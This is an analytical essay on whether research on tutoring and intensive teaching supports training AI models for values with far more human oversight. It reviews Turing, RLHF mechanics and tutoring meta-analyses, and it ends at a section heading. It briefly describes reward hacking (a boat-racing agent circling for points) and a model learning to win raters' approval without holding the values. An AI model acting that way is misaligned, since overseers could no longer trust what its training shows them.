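# What research on one-on-one tutoring implies for training AI models with intensive human oversight

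## What would it mean to teach an AI model one-on-one?

Tutoring is academic teaching that a person gives to one learner or a small group. Researchers have run hundreds of controlled trials of tutoring, special education and other intensive programs, and on the whole children who get much more of a teacher's time learn more than similar children who stay in an ordinary class. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mostly from text, and people judge only a small share of what the models produce. One proposal in artificial intelligence (AI), based on these two facts, is that models would learn human values better if people spent far more time on each unit of their training. The goal of this training, which we can call labor-heavy shaping, is value learning, in which a system acquires the aims and standards that people want it to act on, including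 in situations nobody showed it.

The proposal is strongest when it focuses on what current training leaves out and claims little about what models are. A rater who picks the better of two answers gives the model a single judgment. A tutor who stays with one pupil sees the wrong answer, asks how the pupil reached it, explains, and sets a new problem to check whether the explanation worked. Values seem to need this kind of teaching more than arithmetic does, because a judgment on a single case doesn't show which feature of the case led to it. If a rater marks down a flattering answer, the reason could be the flattery, the length, or a factual error. Someone with an hour to spend could make the reason clear. On this view, current models get so little human time that even a modest increase might help a lot.

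Others have already made parts of this argument. Shah (2026), in *Raising AI*, argues that parents have a tested way of raising capable beings whose values no one can program, and would grant autonomy to AI in stages, as parents do. Shah denies that AI is a child or conscious, and claims to borrow "the method, not the sentiment". The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) proposes teaching values at each stage of a system's growth, and concedes that those values may still fail under stress or bad influence, as people's do. Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025), in *From Model Training to Model Raising*, propose writing values into the training text from the start. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads work on Claude's character at the AI company Anthropic, told Valentine (2026), in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, that developers should at the very least teach models to be good the way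 people teach people, and that skipping this step seemed "kind of crazy". No trial has tested the proposal directly, so for now the case for it rests on inference from children.

### The child machine and the caregiver

The idea is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Alan Turing (1950), in the paper that introduced the Turing test, estimated how much work it would take to program a machine to pass it. He doubted that the program would need more than a billion binary digits. He was then producing about a thousand digits a day, and at that rate sixty people might finish in fifty years if none of their work had to be discarded. Turing suggested instead writing a program to imitate a child's mind and then educating it. He guessed that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, so the program could be short. This would shift the work from programming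 to teaching, which Turing assumed would take about as much effort as teaching a human child.

That is the first form of labor-heavy shaping, and it was an assumption. Turing's 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, discussed educating simple machines by rewards and punishments. By 1950 he had taught one of them a few things, but he thought his method was too unorthodox to count as a real success.

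Turing also explained why rewards alone teach poorly. If the teacher can't communicate in any other way, the information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. In his example, a child who had to discover the poem "Casabianca" through Twenty Questions, with a blow for every "no", would be very sore by the end. In modern units, each yes or no carries at most one bit. Turing proposed adding a second channel, language, which would greatly reduce the number of rewards the teacher had to give.

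A learner may also find a way to collect rewards without doing what the teacher wanted. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) gives examples from machines and families. A boat-racing program with the goal of maximizing points left the track and drove in circles through a harbor full of bonus items. An economist's daughter, who earned a dollar each time she helped her younger brother use the toilet, began force-feeding him water. Christian observes that parents use such incentives as a short-term tactic, not as the foundation of care.

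Parents do more than reward their children, as the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik describes in her 2023 column *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*. Gopnik suggests that anyone working on the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system's goals agree with human ones, should look at the people who raise children. Programmers cannot simply write down what people want, because people often do not know what they want, and they want contradictory things. A fixed set of goals would also become outdated as the world changed. People have always faced both difficulties in raising children. Caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations, and they also give children a protected place to experiment and invent new values for new circumstances.

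Gopnik thinks a parent can succeed with a child who rejects some of what the parent taught, which makes the rest of that account harder to apply to AI. Developers of powerful AI want their models to reject less of what they are taught, at least for now. Askell told Valentine that models should at present be very responsive to human oversight. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, raises a deeper objection, that human values grow out of the practice of caring about things and are not fixed objects that someone could encode. If Rousse is right, extra hours with a teacher would not convey a known set of values to the model faster, and it becomes hard to say what would count as having learned them.

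Gopnik offers caregiving as a way of thinking about AI, not as a training recipe. In an interview that Belshaw quotes at length in *How to Raise Your Artificial Intelligence*, she suggests that it might be "a really powerful metaphor" and adds that nobody is close to raising AIs as if they were humans. She had taken up Turing's child machine in an earlier column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, mainly to contrast the language model GPT-3, which extracted statistical patterns from an enormous body of text, with a child, who learns from real dealings with a few people, animals and objects. In an October 2025 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, she still argued that AI is a cultural technology and not an intelligence. She usually compares it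 to a library, a comparison that fits poorly with the idea of tutoring.

### How a model learns, and where a person can step in

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, and training changes those numbers.

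Pretraining comes first. As Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, explains for engineers, the model predicts the next token again and again across a huge text collection, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the prediction error. Suppose the text reads "the river burst its banks", and the model, given the first four words, assigns "banks" a probability of 0.10. The usual measure of error is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, here 2.3. Calculus then supplies, for each weight separately, the slope of the error: how fast the error would rise or fall if that weight moved a little. The training program moves every weight a small step downhill:

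new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the error for that weight)

That is one weight update, and repeating the procedure is called gradient descent. After many updates, the model might give "banks" a probability of 0.50, which is an error of 0.69. In practice, the program averages over a large batch of text before each update, so no update is based on a single sentence.

People wrote much of the text and decide what goes into the collection, but they do not take part in these updates. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of a model it introduced in June 2026, as a mix of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is data generated by software.

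Fine-tuning applies the same arithmetic to a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically requests paired with good answers. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) puts the number of examples at thousands to millions. People can write the answers, as contractors did for InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. The model then learns to reproduce those answers rather than receiving corrections to its own attempts.

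Feedback on the model's own attempts, or on-policy feedback, arrives with reinforcement learning. The model produces several answers to a request, and human annotators, often paid contractors, rank them. Developers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. In the standard version each answer gets a numerical score, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted preference: a gap of zero means even odds, a gap of one means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73 percent of the time, and a gap of two means about 88 percent. The language model then goes on practicing, the reward model scores each attempt, and the weights move so as to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stays frozen throughout this practice, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with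 Attention* (2026). So most of the practice happens in front of an imitation of the raters, after the raters have gone home. (A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains on the pairs of preferred and rejected answers themselves.)

This can work with very little human time. Christian describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. A person repeatedly compared two video clips and chose the one that was closer to a backflip. After a few hundred choices, made over about an hour, the robot landed it cleanly. By Turing's count, that is a few hundred bits. The result shows that sparse ratings can work for a behavior that is easy to recognize on sight, but honesty is often harder to recognize.

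People can also be involved indirectly. In AI feedback, a model does the rating, often under rules that people wrote. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for Claude. *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026) discusses how the company uses that 20,000-word document in both supervised learning, which is training on examples, and reinforcement learning. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was moving from a simple list of principles toward teaching the model why it should act in certain ways. This is roughly Turing's language channel, except that the teacher writes the lesson once and software delivers it.

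Teaching a model one-on-one must mean human work that leads to changes in its weights, because talking to a finished chatbot does not by itself train it. Türkoğlu distinguishes training from in-context learning, in which a model uses instructions or examples in its input while its weights stay the same. A user can spend an evening explaining kindness to a model without changing it, unless the developer later trains on the conversation. Askell told Valentine that she felt a bit bad that Claude could not remember any of their interactions.

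Counting people also doesn't tell us whether an AI model is being taught one-on-one. About 40 people supplied the ratings and examples for InstructGPT, which is more teachers per student than any school provides. The scarce resource is human time per unit of training (the oversight ratio). This ratio is meaningful only if the unit is specified, which could be one weight update, one finished model, or one episode (a complete attempt by the model at a task).

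### What a tutoring trial measures

Trials of tutoring usually report an effect size, which is the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome, a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. On a reading test whose scores follow a normal bell curve with an average of 500 and an SD of 100, an effect of 0.37 SD, a typical size for tutoring, is worth 37 points. It would move a pupil from 500, the median, to 537, about the 64th percentile of untutored pupils. An effect of 2 SD, which the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed for one-on-one tutoring in 1984, would move the same pupil to 700, about the 98th percentile.

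If every pupil gains the same 37 points (0.37 SD), one who starts at the 10th percentile rises only to about the 18th, because fewer pupils have scores in that range. The scores of tutored and untutored pupils also overlap heavily at 0.37 SD. A randomly chosen tutored pupil would outscore a randomly chosen untutored one about 60 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent if the effect were 2 SD.

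The arithmetic works on any two groups, even badly matched ones. Families who pay for a tutor tend to have more money and care more about school, so their children might have pulled ahead anyway. Schools tend to give tutors to pupils who are failing, which can make tutoring look useless or even harmful. And pupils chosen for one very low score usually do better next time even without help, because the low score was partly bad luck. A randomized trial avoids these problems by assigning learners to the program or a comparison group by chance. The groups then differ at the outset only by luck, even in traits nobody measured, and statisticians can calculate how large a gap luck alone would produce.

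A randomized trial of tutoring against ordinary schooling cannot show which part of the program caused any gains, because it tests the tutor's attention together with extra teaching time and often a different curriculum. Isolating the effect of attention requires a comparison group that gets the same minutes and materials with more pupils per teacher. Models would allow a cleaner experiment than children do, because a developer can copy a partly trained model, give one copy more human feedback than the other, and compare the two.

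### Skills, values and the kind of learner

The proposal treats three questions as one: whether more human attention improves a learner's skills, whether it improves the learner's values, and whether either result holds for an AI model.

Nearly all the strong evidence for tutoring concerns skills such as reading and mathematics. Models seem to need human attention least when learning skills, provided that a program can check the answers. Türkoğlu cites DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks of accuracy and format, and no human raters. Its accuracy on a 2024 competition mathematics test rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Honesty and fairness have no answer key, which is a reason to involve people but also makes the mathematics and reading trials weak support for doing so.

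Values are harder to test than skills, as well as harder to teach. A reading test shows whether a pupil can read, but a child who gives the right answers about honesty has shown only that he knows what adults think of lying. Whether he lies is best observed when he believes nobody is looking. Models can also know the right answer without acting on it, and the gap may be wider for them because reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards whatever the raters approve of. Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was happening inside it. A very attentive teacher could, in principle, produce a model that is expert at winning the teacher's approval.

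Turing divided the problem into the child program and the education, and warned that the two "remain very closely connected". He expected experimenters to teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another. Tutoring trials vary only the education. Every pupil in them is a human child who remembers yesterday's lesson and had lived among people for years before the tutoring began. Applying a trial's result to a model assumes that the model also has whatever made the tutor's attention work on the child, which no trial on children can establish.

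## How much does tutoring raise learning, and does more tutor time raise it further?

The best-known estimate of tutoring's effect is two standard deviations, from Bloom's 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem", but later trials have put the average effect at about a fifth of that, and at less than a tenth in large programs. The essay described tutoring as "the best learning conditions we can devise". No school system could afford a tutor for every pupil, so Bloom asked researchers to look for cheaper methods that came close. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, used the two-sigma claim to promote an AI tutor.

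### Where the two sigmas came from

In Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, Paul von Hippel traced Bloom's estimate for tutoring, 2.00 SD, to its source. The famous graph of test-score distributions in Bloom's essay was a freehand illustration, not fitted to any data. Bloom said he had adapted his table of effects from a paper by Herb Walberg, but Walberg's estimate for tutoring was 0.40 SD. Bloom kept the 0.40 under a narrower label, "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring", and added a new entry for tutoring, 2.00, at the top. The new figure came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

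Von Hippel expected little of Anania's and Burke's dissertations but ended up liking them. Anania and Burke each ran a small three-week experiment. They randomly assigned fourth, fifth and eighth graders to ordinary whole-class teaching, tutoring, or what Bloom called mastery learning, in which a teacher instructs the whole class and then gives pupils individual feedback. The younger pupils learned probability and the eighth graders learned cartography. The tutored pupils outscored the whole-class group by about 2 standard deviations.

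But the tutored pupils had received much more than a tutor. Everyone took a quiz at the end of each unit. A tutored pupil who scored below 80 percent (in Anania's experiment) or 90 percent (in Burke's) got corrections and took a second quiz with new questions, then repeated the process if the score was still too low. Pupils in the whole-class group never had a second quiz. In Anania's experiment, these rounds raised tutored pupils' scores from the first quiz to the retest by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three. Burke estimated that they also added about an hour of teaching a week. The tutors, unlike the other instructors, had been trained to give feedback, ask leading questions and praise progress. Tutoring also replaced classroom teaching, whereas most school programs add tutoring to it.

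Pupils in the mastery-learning group had the quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and they outscored the whole-class group by about 1.1 SD. That leaves about 0.9 SD of the total gain for tutoring. This subtraction assumes that quizzes help as much with a tutor as without one, and the 0.9 SD still includes whatever the tutors' special training contributed. The result weakens the case for citing Bloom as a reason to spend more human time on each learner, because one teacher with a full class produced about half of the gain.

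Even the 0.9 SD depends on the exam. Anania and Burke chose probability and cartography because the pupils knew nothing about them, and tested only what they had taught. In a 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik found that tutoring raised scores by 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers, but by only 0.27 SD on broader standardized tests. So Bloom's students probably measured roughly the usual effect of good tutoring on a narrow test, plus the effect of mastery learning. Nobody has replicated the full 2 SD. The difference between narrow and broad tests also matters for teaching values to a model, because a test limited to what was taught wouldn't show how the model behaves in new situations.

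### Smaller effects in larger programs

Later reviews drew on far more trials than Bloom did. Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan pooled 96 studies in 2020 and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, with no study reaching 2 SD. A research summary from the National Student Support Accelerator, a tutoring research group at Stanford University, lists a pooled effect of 0.288 SD for what appears to be the published version of the same review.

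*What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) is the largest meta-analysis of tutoring trials. It combines 265 randomized trials from 1967 to 2023, averaging their results and giving more weight to the more precise ones. The meta-analysis includes only academic tutoring by someone other than a parent, for school-age pupils in groups of eight or fewer. Kraft and colleagues preferred estimates of the effect of offering tutoring, which are lowered by pupils who were given a place but never attended. The cover of one version of the working paper gives 282 trials, but the revised version uses 265 throughout. The Review of Educational Research published the journal version online in June 2026.

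Across all the trials in the working paper, the average effect was 0.42 SD. But 59 percent of those trials tested programs with fewer than 100 tutored pupils, and the effect falls steeply as programs grow:

| Pupils assigned to tutoring | All trials (SD) | US programs judged by standardized tests (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
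| 1,000 or more | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Kraft and colleagues prefer the right-hand column because American school districts that buy tutoring want to raise standardized test scores. About three quarters of US public school pupils attend districts large enough to need a program of the size in the bottom row. The estimate in that row, 0.16 SD, is the least certain. Only nine of the 265 trials were that large, and the standard error, which measures how far chance could have moved the estimate, is 0.15 SD. The true average could be zero or more than 0.4 SD. Individual programs vary even more. The researchers' prediction interval for a single new program of any size runs from a loss of 0.31 SD to a gain of 1.16 SD.

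Very large programs have rarely had randomized trials, so Kraft and colleagues also looked at studies that compared tutored pupils with similar untutored ones. In eight US districts that provided tutoring or small-group teaching to more than 12,000 pupils in 2022–23, the gains were 0.03 SD in mathematics and 0.07 SD in reading, neither distinguishable from zero. In Nashville, which staffed its program with its own teachers and got pupils to attend, there was a gain of 0.09 SD in reading and none in mathematics. England's National Tutoring Programme was followed by gains of 0.06 SD in mathematics and 0.03 SD in English for younger pupils, and by none for pupils in years 10 and 11. Auditors of a statewide program in Victoria, Australia, found no significant effect.

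Two experiments published in 2026 fit the same pattern. *From pilot to policy* (Calle, Gortazar and colleagues, 2026) tested online tutoring after a government had taken over its delivery. The tutoring raised standardized mathematics scores by 0.11 SD, about a third of the effect in the original pilot. According to *About tutoring* (Pedro, 2026), Elizabeth Huffaker and colleagues found no positive effects from another large online program. Barnum (2026), in *High-dosage tutoring was supposed to transform learning. What happened?*, calls the latest research sobering but thinks it would be foolish to give up on tutoring so soon. That seems right, given how little most educational programs achieve. Kraft and colleagues consider even 0.16 SD impressive for a large program.

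### Why the effect shrinks

Kraft and colleagues consider four explanations for the decline, all of which can be true at once. The decline could be an artifact of research methods, or larger programs could offer a weaker version of tutoring, serve pupils who benefit less, or run less well.

Selective reporting could make tutoring look more effective than it is, and Kraft and colleagues call the evidence for this mixed. The spread of effects around the average showed no sign that researchers had abandoned small trials with disappointing results, and there was little sign that they had nudged results past the usual thresholds for statistical significance. However, studies in peer-reviewed journals averaged 0.45 SD, while other reports averaged 0.22 SD. Journals may have turned away weak results, but the unreviewed reports are also newer, and newer studies generally find smaller effects (0.58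 SD in the 2000s and 0.27 SD since 2020).

The choice of test matters a good deal, as it did for Bloom. When Kraft and colleagues controlled for other features of the study and the program, effects were 0.22 SD larger on tests written by the researchers than on standardized tests. That difference exceeds the estimated effect of the largest US programs. But it does not explain the decline in effects as programs grow, because when they dropped all the researcher-made tests, the effect still fell from 0.46 SD in the smallest programs to 0.14 SD in the largest.

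Effect sizes can also be inflated when the pupils in a trial have similar scores, because an effect size divides the gain by the standard deviation (SD) of scores. Suppose tutoring adds 5 points on a test where the national SD is 15. The effect is 0.33 SD using the national figure, but 0.50 SD if the researcher uses the trial pupils' own SD and that is only 10. Kraft and colleagues think some inflation of this kind is likely because 89 percent of the tutoring programs targeted low-performing pupils, and it may be worse in small programs, which can choose pupils more precisely.

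Trials can also underestimate the effect of tutoring, because tutoring may help pupils who don't receive it. In *Helping the Many by Tutoring the Few*, a 2026 trial, researchers randomized 81 whole schools in Denmark, tutored a few kindergartners in each, and tested all 2,583 children. The children they had aimed to help gained 0.38 SD in decoding, the skill of turning letters into sounds, and their untutored classmates gained at least 0.19 SD. Most tutoring trials compare pupils within the same school. If the untutored pupils in such a trial gained 0.19 SD from their classmates' tutoring, a true effect of 0.38 SD would be measured as 0.19 SD. It is unclear whether this bias is larger for large programs, since a large program may simply cover more schools.

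Larger programs tend to offer somewhat less intensive tutoring. About 39 percent of programs with 400 or more pupils tutored them one-on-one, compared with 49 percent of those with fewer than 100. Programs with 1,000 or more pupils planned an average of 27 hours of tutoring, compared with 39 hours for those with 100 to 399. But the largest programs were also more likely to employ teachers and teaching assistants as tutors, which should help. Such differences, together with the subject, the test and the date of the study, accounted for only about 30 percent of the relationship between program size and effect.

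A growing program may also run out of the pupils who gain most. In the meta-analysis, 29 percent of pupils in the smaller programs received special education and 31 percent were learning English, compared with 18 and 17 percent in programs with 100 pupils or more. In *Beyond the Classroom*, Shakeel (2025) randomly assigned 333 pupils in grades two to five to either reading tutoring in groups of up to three or their usual activities, mostly reading software. The program started late, when many of the struggling pupils it was meant for were already in other programs, so stronger readers took some of the places. Tutoring had no significant average effect. Pupils who began below the median for their grade gained 0.20 SD, while those who began above it lost 0.15 SD, though the loss was on the edge of statistical significance. The stronger readers may have learned more from the activities that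 tutoring replaced.

Finally, large programs are hard to run. Only 17 percent of US principals in a national survey reported no barriers to providing tutoring effectively. Districts struggled to hire tutors, fit sessions into the day and get pupils to attend. The meta-analysis mostly doesn't capture these failures, because it recorded the hours that programs planned, and the hours pupils received were unknown. *The Dosage Dilemma*, an April 2026 study of three ways to deliver tutoring in school, describes participation rates that rarely reach the desired level. According to Education Next, four large districts that bought private tutoring between 2008 and 2012 paid $1,100 to $2,000 for each eligible pupil, and the pupils got about half an hour a week with a tutor. Only Chicago saw any benefit, which averaged 0.06 SD. A developer who hired thousands of teachers for a model would face some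 of the same trouble with recruitment and quality, but not with attendance.

Tutoring programs that follow the usual recommendations lose less of their effect as they grow. The recommended package is tutoring in person, at school, during the school day, in groups of no more than three, at least three times a week, with a set curriculum and at least 15 hours in total. Across all trials, the effect was 54 percent smaller in programs with 400 to 999 pupils than in the smallest programs. Among trials of the full package, it was 44 percent smaller. In recent US trials that used standardized tests, once extreme results were excluded, programs with the package showed no decline up to 1,000 pupils, although the estimate for the larger ones rests on only 16 results. Nobody knows whether the package works beyond that size, because only one of the largest programs used it.

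### One pupil per tutor, or several

If a tutor's attention is what makes tutoring work, a pupil who has it alone should learn more than one who shares it. Kraft and colleagues found a difference in that direction, and its size depends on which trials they included:

| Pupils per tutor | All trials (SD) | US programs judged by standardized tests (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
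| 3 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 5 or more | 0.91 | 0.24 |

The 0.91 SD comes from a few extreme results and disappears in the right-hand column. In US programs, one-on-one tutoring still has a clear advantage of 0.17 SD over tutoring in pairs, but there is hardly any difference between groups of two and groups of five or more. Programs that can afford one tutor per pupil may also be better in other ways. When Kraft and colleagues held the other recorded features constant, none of the differences between tutor-to-pupil ratios was statistically significant.

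Ten trials get around this problem by randomly assigning pupils to different group sizes. Three compared one pupil per tutor with two. The largest, with 1,080 tutored pupils, found advantages of 0.06 and 0.03 SD for one-on-one reading tutoring, and another, with 607 pupils, found 0.09 SD. The third had only 54 pupils, and those taught in pairs did better on all seven of its measures. Two trials compared one pupil per tutor with three. One found an advantage of 0.14 SD for individual tutoring, and the other found advantages of 0.23 to 0.63 SD, depending on the measure. Four trials of elementary mathematics compared groups of two with groups of five. Two of these found differences close to zero on most measures, while the other two found some differences as large as 0.76 and 0.77 SD. The last trial compared groups of four with groups of thirteen, and its results ranged from 0.10 SD in favor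 of the larger groups to 0.26 SD in favor of the smaller ones.

Pupils tutored in smaller groups did better more often than they did worse, but mostly by margins that chance could explain. The advantages were also smaller in the large trials than in several of the small ones, so a cautious guess is that one-on-one tutoring adds less than 0.1 SD compared with tutoring in pairs.

Schools can get more total learning from a tutor's time by tutoring pupils in groups. Based on the averages for all trials, a tutor who spends a set number of hours with one pupil raises that pupil's learning by 0.43 SD. Spending the same hours with four pupils raises each pupil's learning by 0.34 SD, or 1.36 SD in total, about three times as much. A school with a fixed budget and many struggling pupils should therefore often choose groups, even if each pupil would learn slightly more one-on-one.

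A developer with one important model is in a different position, and might be willing to pay four times as much for a small improvement. If models responded as pupils do, the ratio trials would imply that the extra money buys a small improvement. The comparison is weak because pupils who share a tutor still hear nearly everything the tutor explains, including corrections to other pupils' mistakes, while a model's episode that no person looks at gets nothing directly from a person. The trials test reducing a pupil's share of a tutor's attention from all of it to a half or a fifth, so they don't show what happens with no direct human attention, which is the case for most of a model's training.

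Who does the tutoring seems to matter little. Average effects across all trials were 0.38 SD for teachers, 0.43 SD for teaching assistants, 0.40 SD for college students and 0.36 SD for other schoolchildren. With other features held constant, the effect of tutoring by schoolchildren was only 0.06 SD smaller than that of tutoring by teachers, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### More hours of tutoring

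On average, tutoring programs with more planned hours had smaller effects. Across all the trials, Kraft and colleagues found effects of 0.54 SD for programs of under 15 planned hours, 0.48 SD for 15 to 29 hours, 0.47 SD for 30 to 44 hours, 0.42 SD for 45 to 59 hours, and 0.26 SD for 60 hours or more. In US programs with standardized tests there is no steady trend, but the longest programs still had the smallest effect, at 0.24 SD.

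Programs of 60 hours or more had smaller effects than shorter ones, even after Kraft and colleagues adjusted for the program features they had recorded. This doesn't show that extra hours do harm, because the longest programs tend to go to the pupils with the most serious difficulties, and Kraft and colleagues suspect that this kind of selection remains after their adjustment. Short and long programs also differ in other ways. For example, a short, well-organized pilot with a narrow test can easily show a larger effect than a long program that half the pupils skip.

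Only four trials have randomly assigned pupils to different amounts of tutoring. Pupils with more hours did better in 11 of the 14 comparisons, but this isn't decisive because three of the trials had fewer than 60 tutored pupils. With about 25 pupils in each group, chance alone routinely produces a difference of 0.28 SD if results aren't adjusted for pupils' earlier scores. One trial had kindergartners meet tutors either two or four times a week, for totals of roughly 36 and 72 hours. Its seven measures ranged from 0.12 SD worse to 0.18 SD better for pupils with more hours. The smallest trial, with 35 pupils, compared five half-hour sessions a week with ten. Its results ranged from 0.76 SD worse to 0.54 SD better with ten sessions, so it provides almost no evidence either way.

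The answer depends mostly on the remaining trial. Michela Carlana and Eliana La Ferrara tested online tutoring for middle schoolers during the pandemic, with 530 tutored pupils, and assigned some to three hours a week and others to six. The pupils with six hours scored 0.22 SD higher than those with three, more than twice the 0.09 SD gain that the same researchers found from tutoring pupils alone instead of in pairs. If the results hold elsewhere, doubling the hours helps a pupil more than switching from pairs to one-on-one sessions, although both changes double each pupil's tutor time.

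### The Personalized Learning Initiative

The biggest recent test of tutoring in ordinary American schools comes from the University of Chicago Education Lab and the research organization MDRC. It built on a program by the nonprofit Saga Education, in which a tutor with 100 hours of training taught mathematics to two pupils at a time, every day. Before the pandemic, researchers tested this program and a cheaper version in which a tutor worked with four pupils who spent every other day on educational software. The Education Lab reports that the cheaper version cost a third less, needed half as many tutors, and was no less effective. The Personalized Learning Initiative then asked districts to adapt both models to their own schools.

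*Personalized Learning Initiative Interim Report* (Bhatt, Chau and colleagues, 2025) gives results for 2023–24. The researchers randomized 17,330 pupils across eight partners, including Chicago, Miami-Dade County and schools in New Mexico. Some pupils were offered intensive tutoring, usually in groups of three or four, and others a lower-cost model, typically with eight pupils per tutor and some time on software (one district used software alone). The rest carried on as usual.

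Pupils who took part in the intensive model gained 0.055 SD, and those in the lower-cost model gained 0.085 SD. Both effects are statistically significant but small, about one to two months of learning. Comparing them directly with the meta-analysis's figures flatters them, because they estimate the benefit for pupils who took part, while Kraft and colleagues preferred the average effect across everyone offered tutoring.

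The intensive model cost about $2,000 a pupil and the lower-cost model about $1,200. Per $1,000 spent, the intensive model raised scores by 0.028 SD and the lower-cost model by 0.071 SD, about two and a half times as much. On a test with an SD of 100 points, those gains are roughly 3 and 7 points. The team describes its cost estimates as preliminary.

The result does not show that less human attention teaches better. The two averages come from different sets of places, since all eight partners offered the intensive model and only six offered the other. Judging by the reported levels of statistical significance, the gap of 0.03 SD is also only about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The result still counts against the idea that more tutor time per pupil is always worth buying, because districts roughly halved the tutor's attention, replaced part of it with software,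 and could not detect a loss.

Results had looked much better a year earlier. K-12 Dive reported that pupils tutored in Chicago and in Fulton County, Georgia, gained two thirds of a school year in mathematics in 2022–23. One possible reason for the weaker results in the later study is that many of its partners were in their first year and did not start tutoring until spring. The Hechinger Report suggests another, that schools gave extra help to all pupils after the pandemic, including those in the comparison group. It also quotes Philip Oreopoulos, who worked on both the 2020 review and the new trial, on how difficult such programs are to run.

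Bhatt and colleagues think the main problem was too little tutoring time. Pupils in the original Saga studies received about 34 to 82 hours of tutoring a year (2,030 to 4,940 minutes), while pupils in the 2023–24 programs received about 11 to 38 hours (631 to 2,287 minutes). Education Week (2025) reports that research favors at least three sessions a week and about 50 hours over a single semester. Most districts had set targets far below Saga's and then missed them, and schools told the researchers that too many other things competed for time in the school day.

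Sites that scheduled more minutes of tutoring tended to have larger gains, and the gain per minute was similar to Saga's. The largest effect was in New Mexico, for which THE Journal's *You've Paid for Tutoring. Here's How to Make Sure It Works* (2025) reports more than 2,000 minutes a year and about 3.5 months of extra learning. Bhatt and colleagues conclude that schools should keep tutoring and do more of it.

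The plot is weaker support for that advice than it seems, though the advice may well be good. Nobody assigned the sites to give more or fewer minutes, and a district that can organize 2,000 minutes of tutoring is probably better at other things too. The plot also includes only eight sites for the intensive model and six for the cheaper one. Finally, the researchers forced their trend lines through zero minutes and zero gain, so the lines slope upward whenever tutoring helps on average, even if the sites with more minutes gained no more than the others.

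This result differs from the meta-analysis, where longer programs had smaller effects, partly because the two studies measured different things. Kraft and colleagues had to use planned hours, and a program that plans 60 hours may deliver 20. The initiative had attendance data, and it compared more similar programs, since its sites shared a research team, a school year and similar designs. Also, no site in the initiative averaged more than 38 hours, while the clearest drop in the meta-analysis is at 60 hours and above. Both patterns would appear if the first few dozen hours each added something and later ones added less, but neither study can establish that, because neither randomly assigned the hours. The trial by Carlana and La Ferrara did randomly assign hours, and it is the strongest single piece of evidence that more tutoring produces more learning.

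How tutoring hours are spread may matter as much as their number. In *Early literacy tutoring and children's reading trajectories*, Jung, Robinson and colleagues (2026) followed 815 kindergartners for four years in a randomized trial of the Chapter One program. Part-time tutors gave each child individual reading lessons of five to ten minutes in or near the classroom, totaling about 15 minutes a week. The children also practiced on a computer for about 10 minutes a day. Once a child reached the expected level, the tutor cut back to brief check-ins or lighter support and spent the freed time on classmates who were still learning to decode words.

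Children with access to the program scored 0.12 to 0.17 SD higher on state reading tests in grades one to three, although the third-grade estimate is imprecise. The program cost about $416 a year per pupil, or $1,665 over the four years. Dividing the smallest estimate by the full four-year cost gives 0.07 SD per $1,000, the same as the initiative's cheaper model, and the other estimates give a higher figure. Fifteen minutes a week over a 36-week school year is nine hours with a tutor, less than pupils received at any of the initiative's sites.

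The comparison is between young children learning to read and a group of mostly older children learning mathematics, so it doesn't show how long a tutor should spend with a learner. But it is evidence against a fixed amount of learning per minute. The children in Chapter One spent more than three times as many minutes with the software as with the tutor, and tutors stopped working with a child who no longer needed them.

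## What do the most intensive programs in special education achieve?

Early intensive behavioral intervention teaches young autistic children one at a time through reward and repetition, usually for 20 to 40 hours a week and often for two years or more. At 40 hours a week, a child spends about as long with a teacher in two weeks as pupils in the original Saga studies spent with a tutor in a year, which was at most about 82 hours. If very large amounts of human attention change learners in ways that ordinary tutoring can't, we should see it in these children.

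The method comes from applied behavior analysis (ABA), a branch of psychology that studies how an action's consequences make it more or less frequent. In its most structured form, discrete trial teaching, an adult sits facing the child and gives an instruction such as "touch your nose". If the child does nothing, the adult prompts the child, perhaps by guiding the child's hand. A correct response earns an immediate reward, such as praise, a toy or a bite of food. Then the adult repeats the instruction and helps a little less. Programs usually begin with imitation and simple instructions, then move on to speech, play, dressing and classroom skills.

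### Forty hours a week

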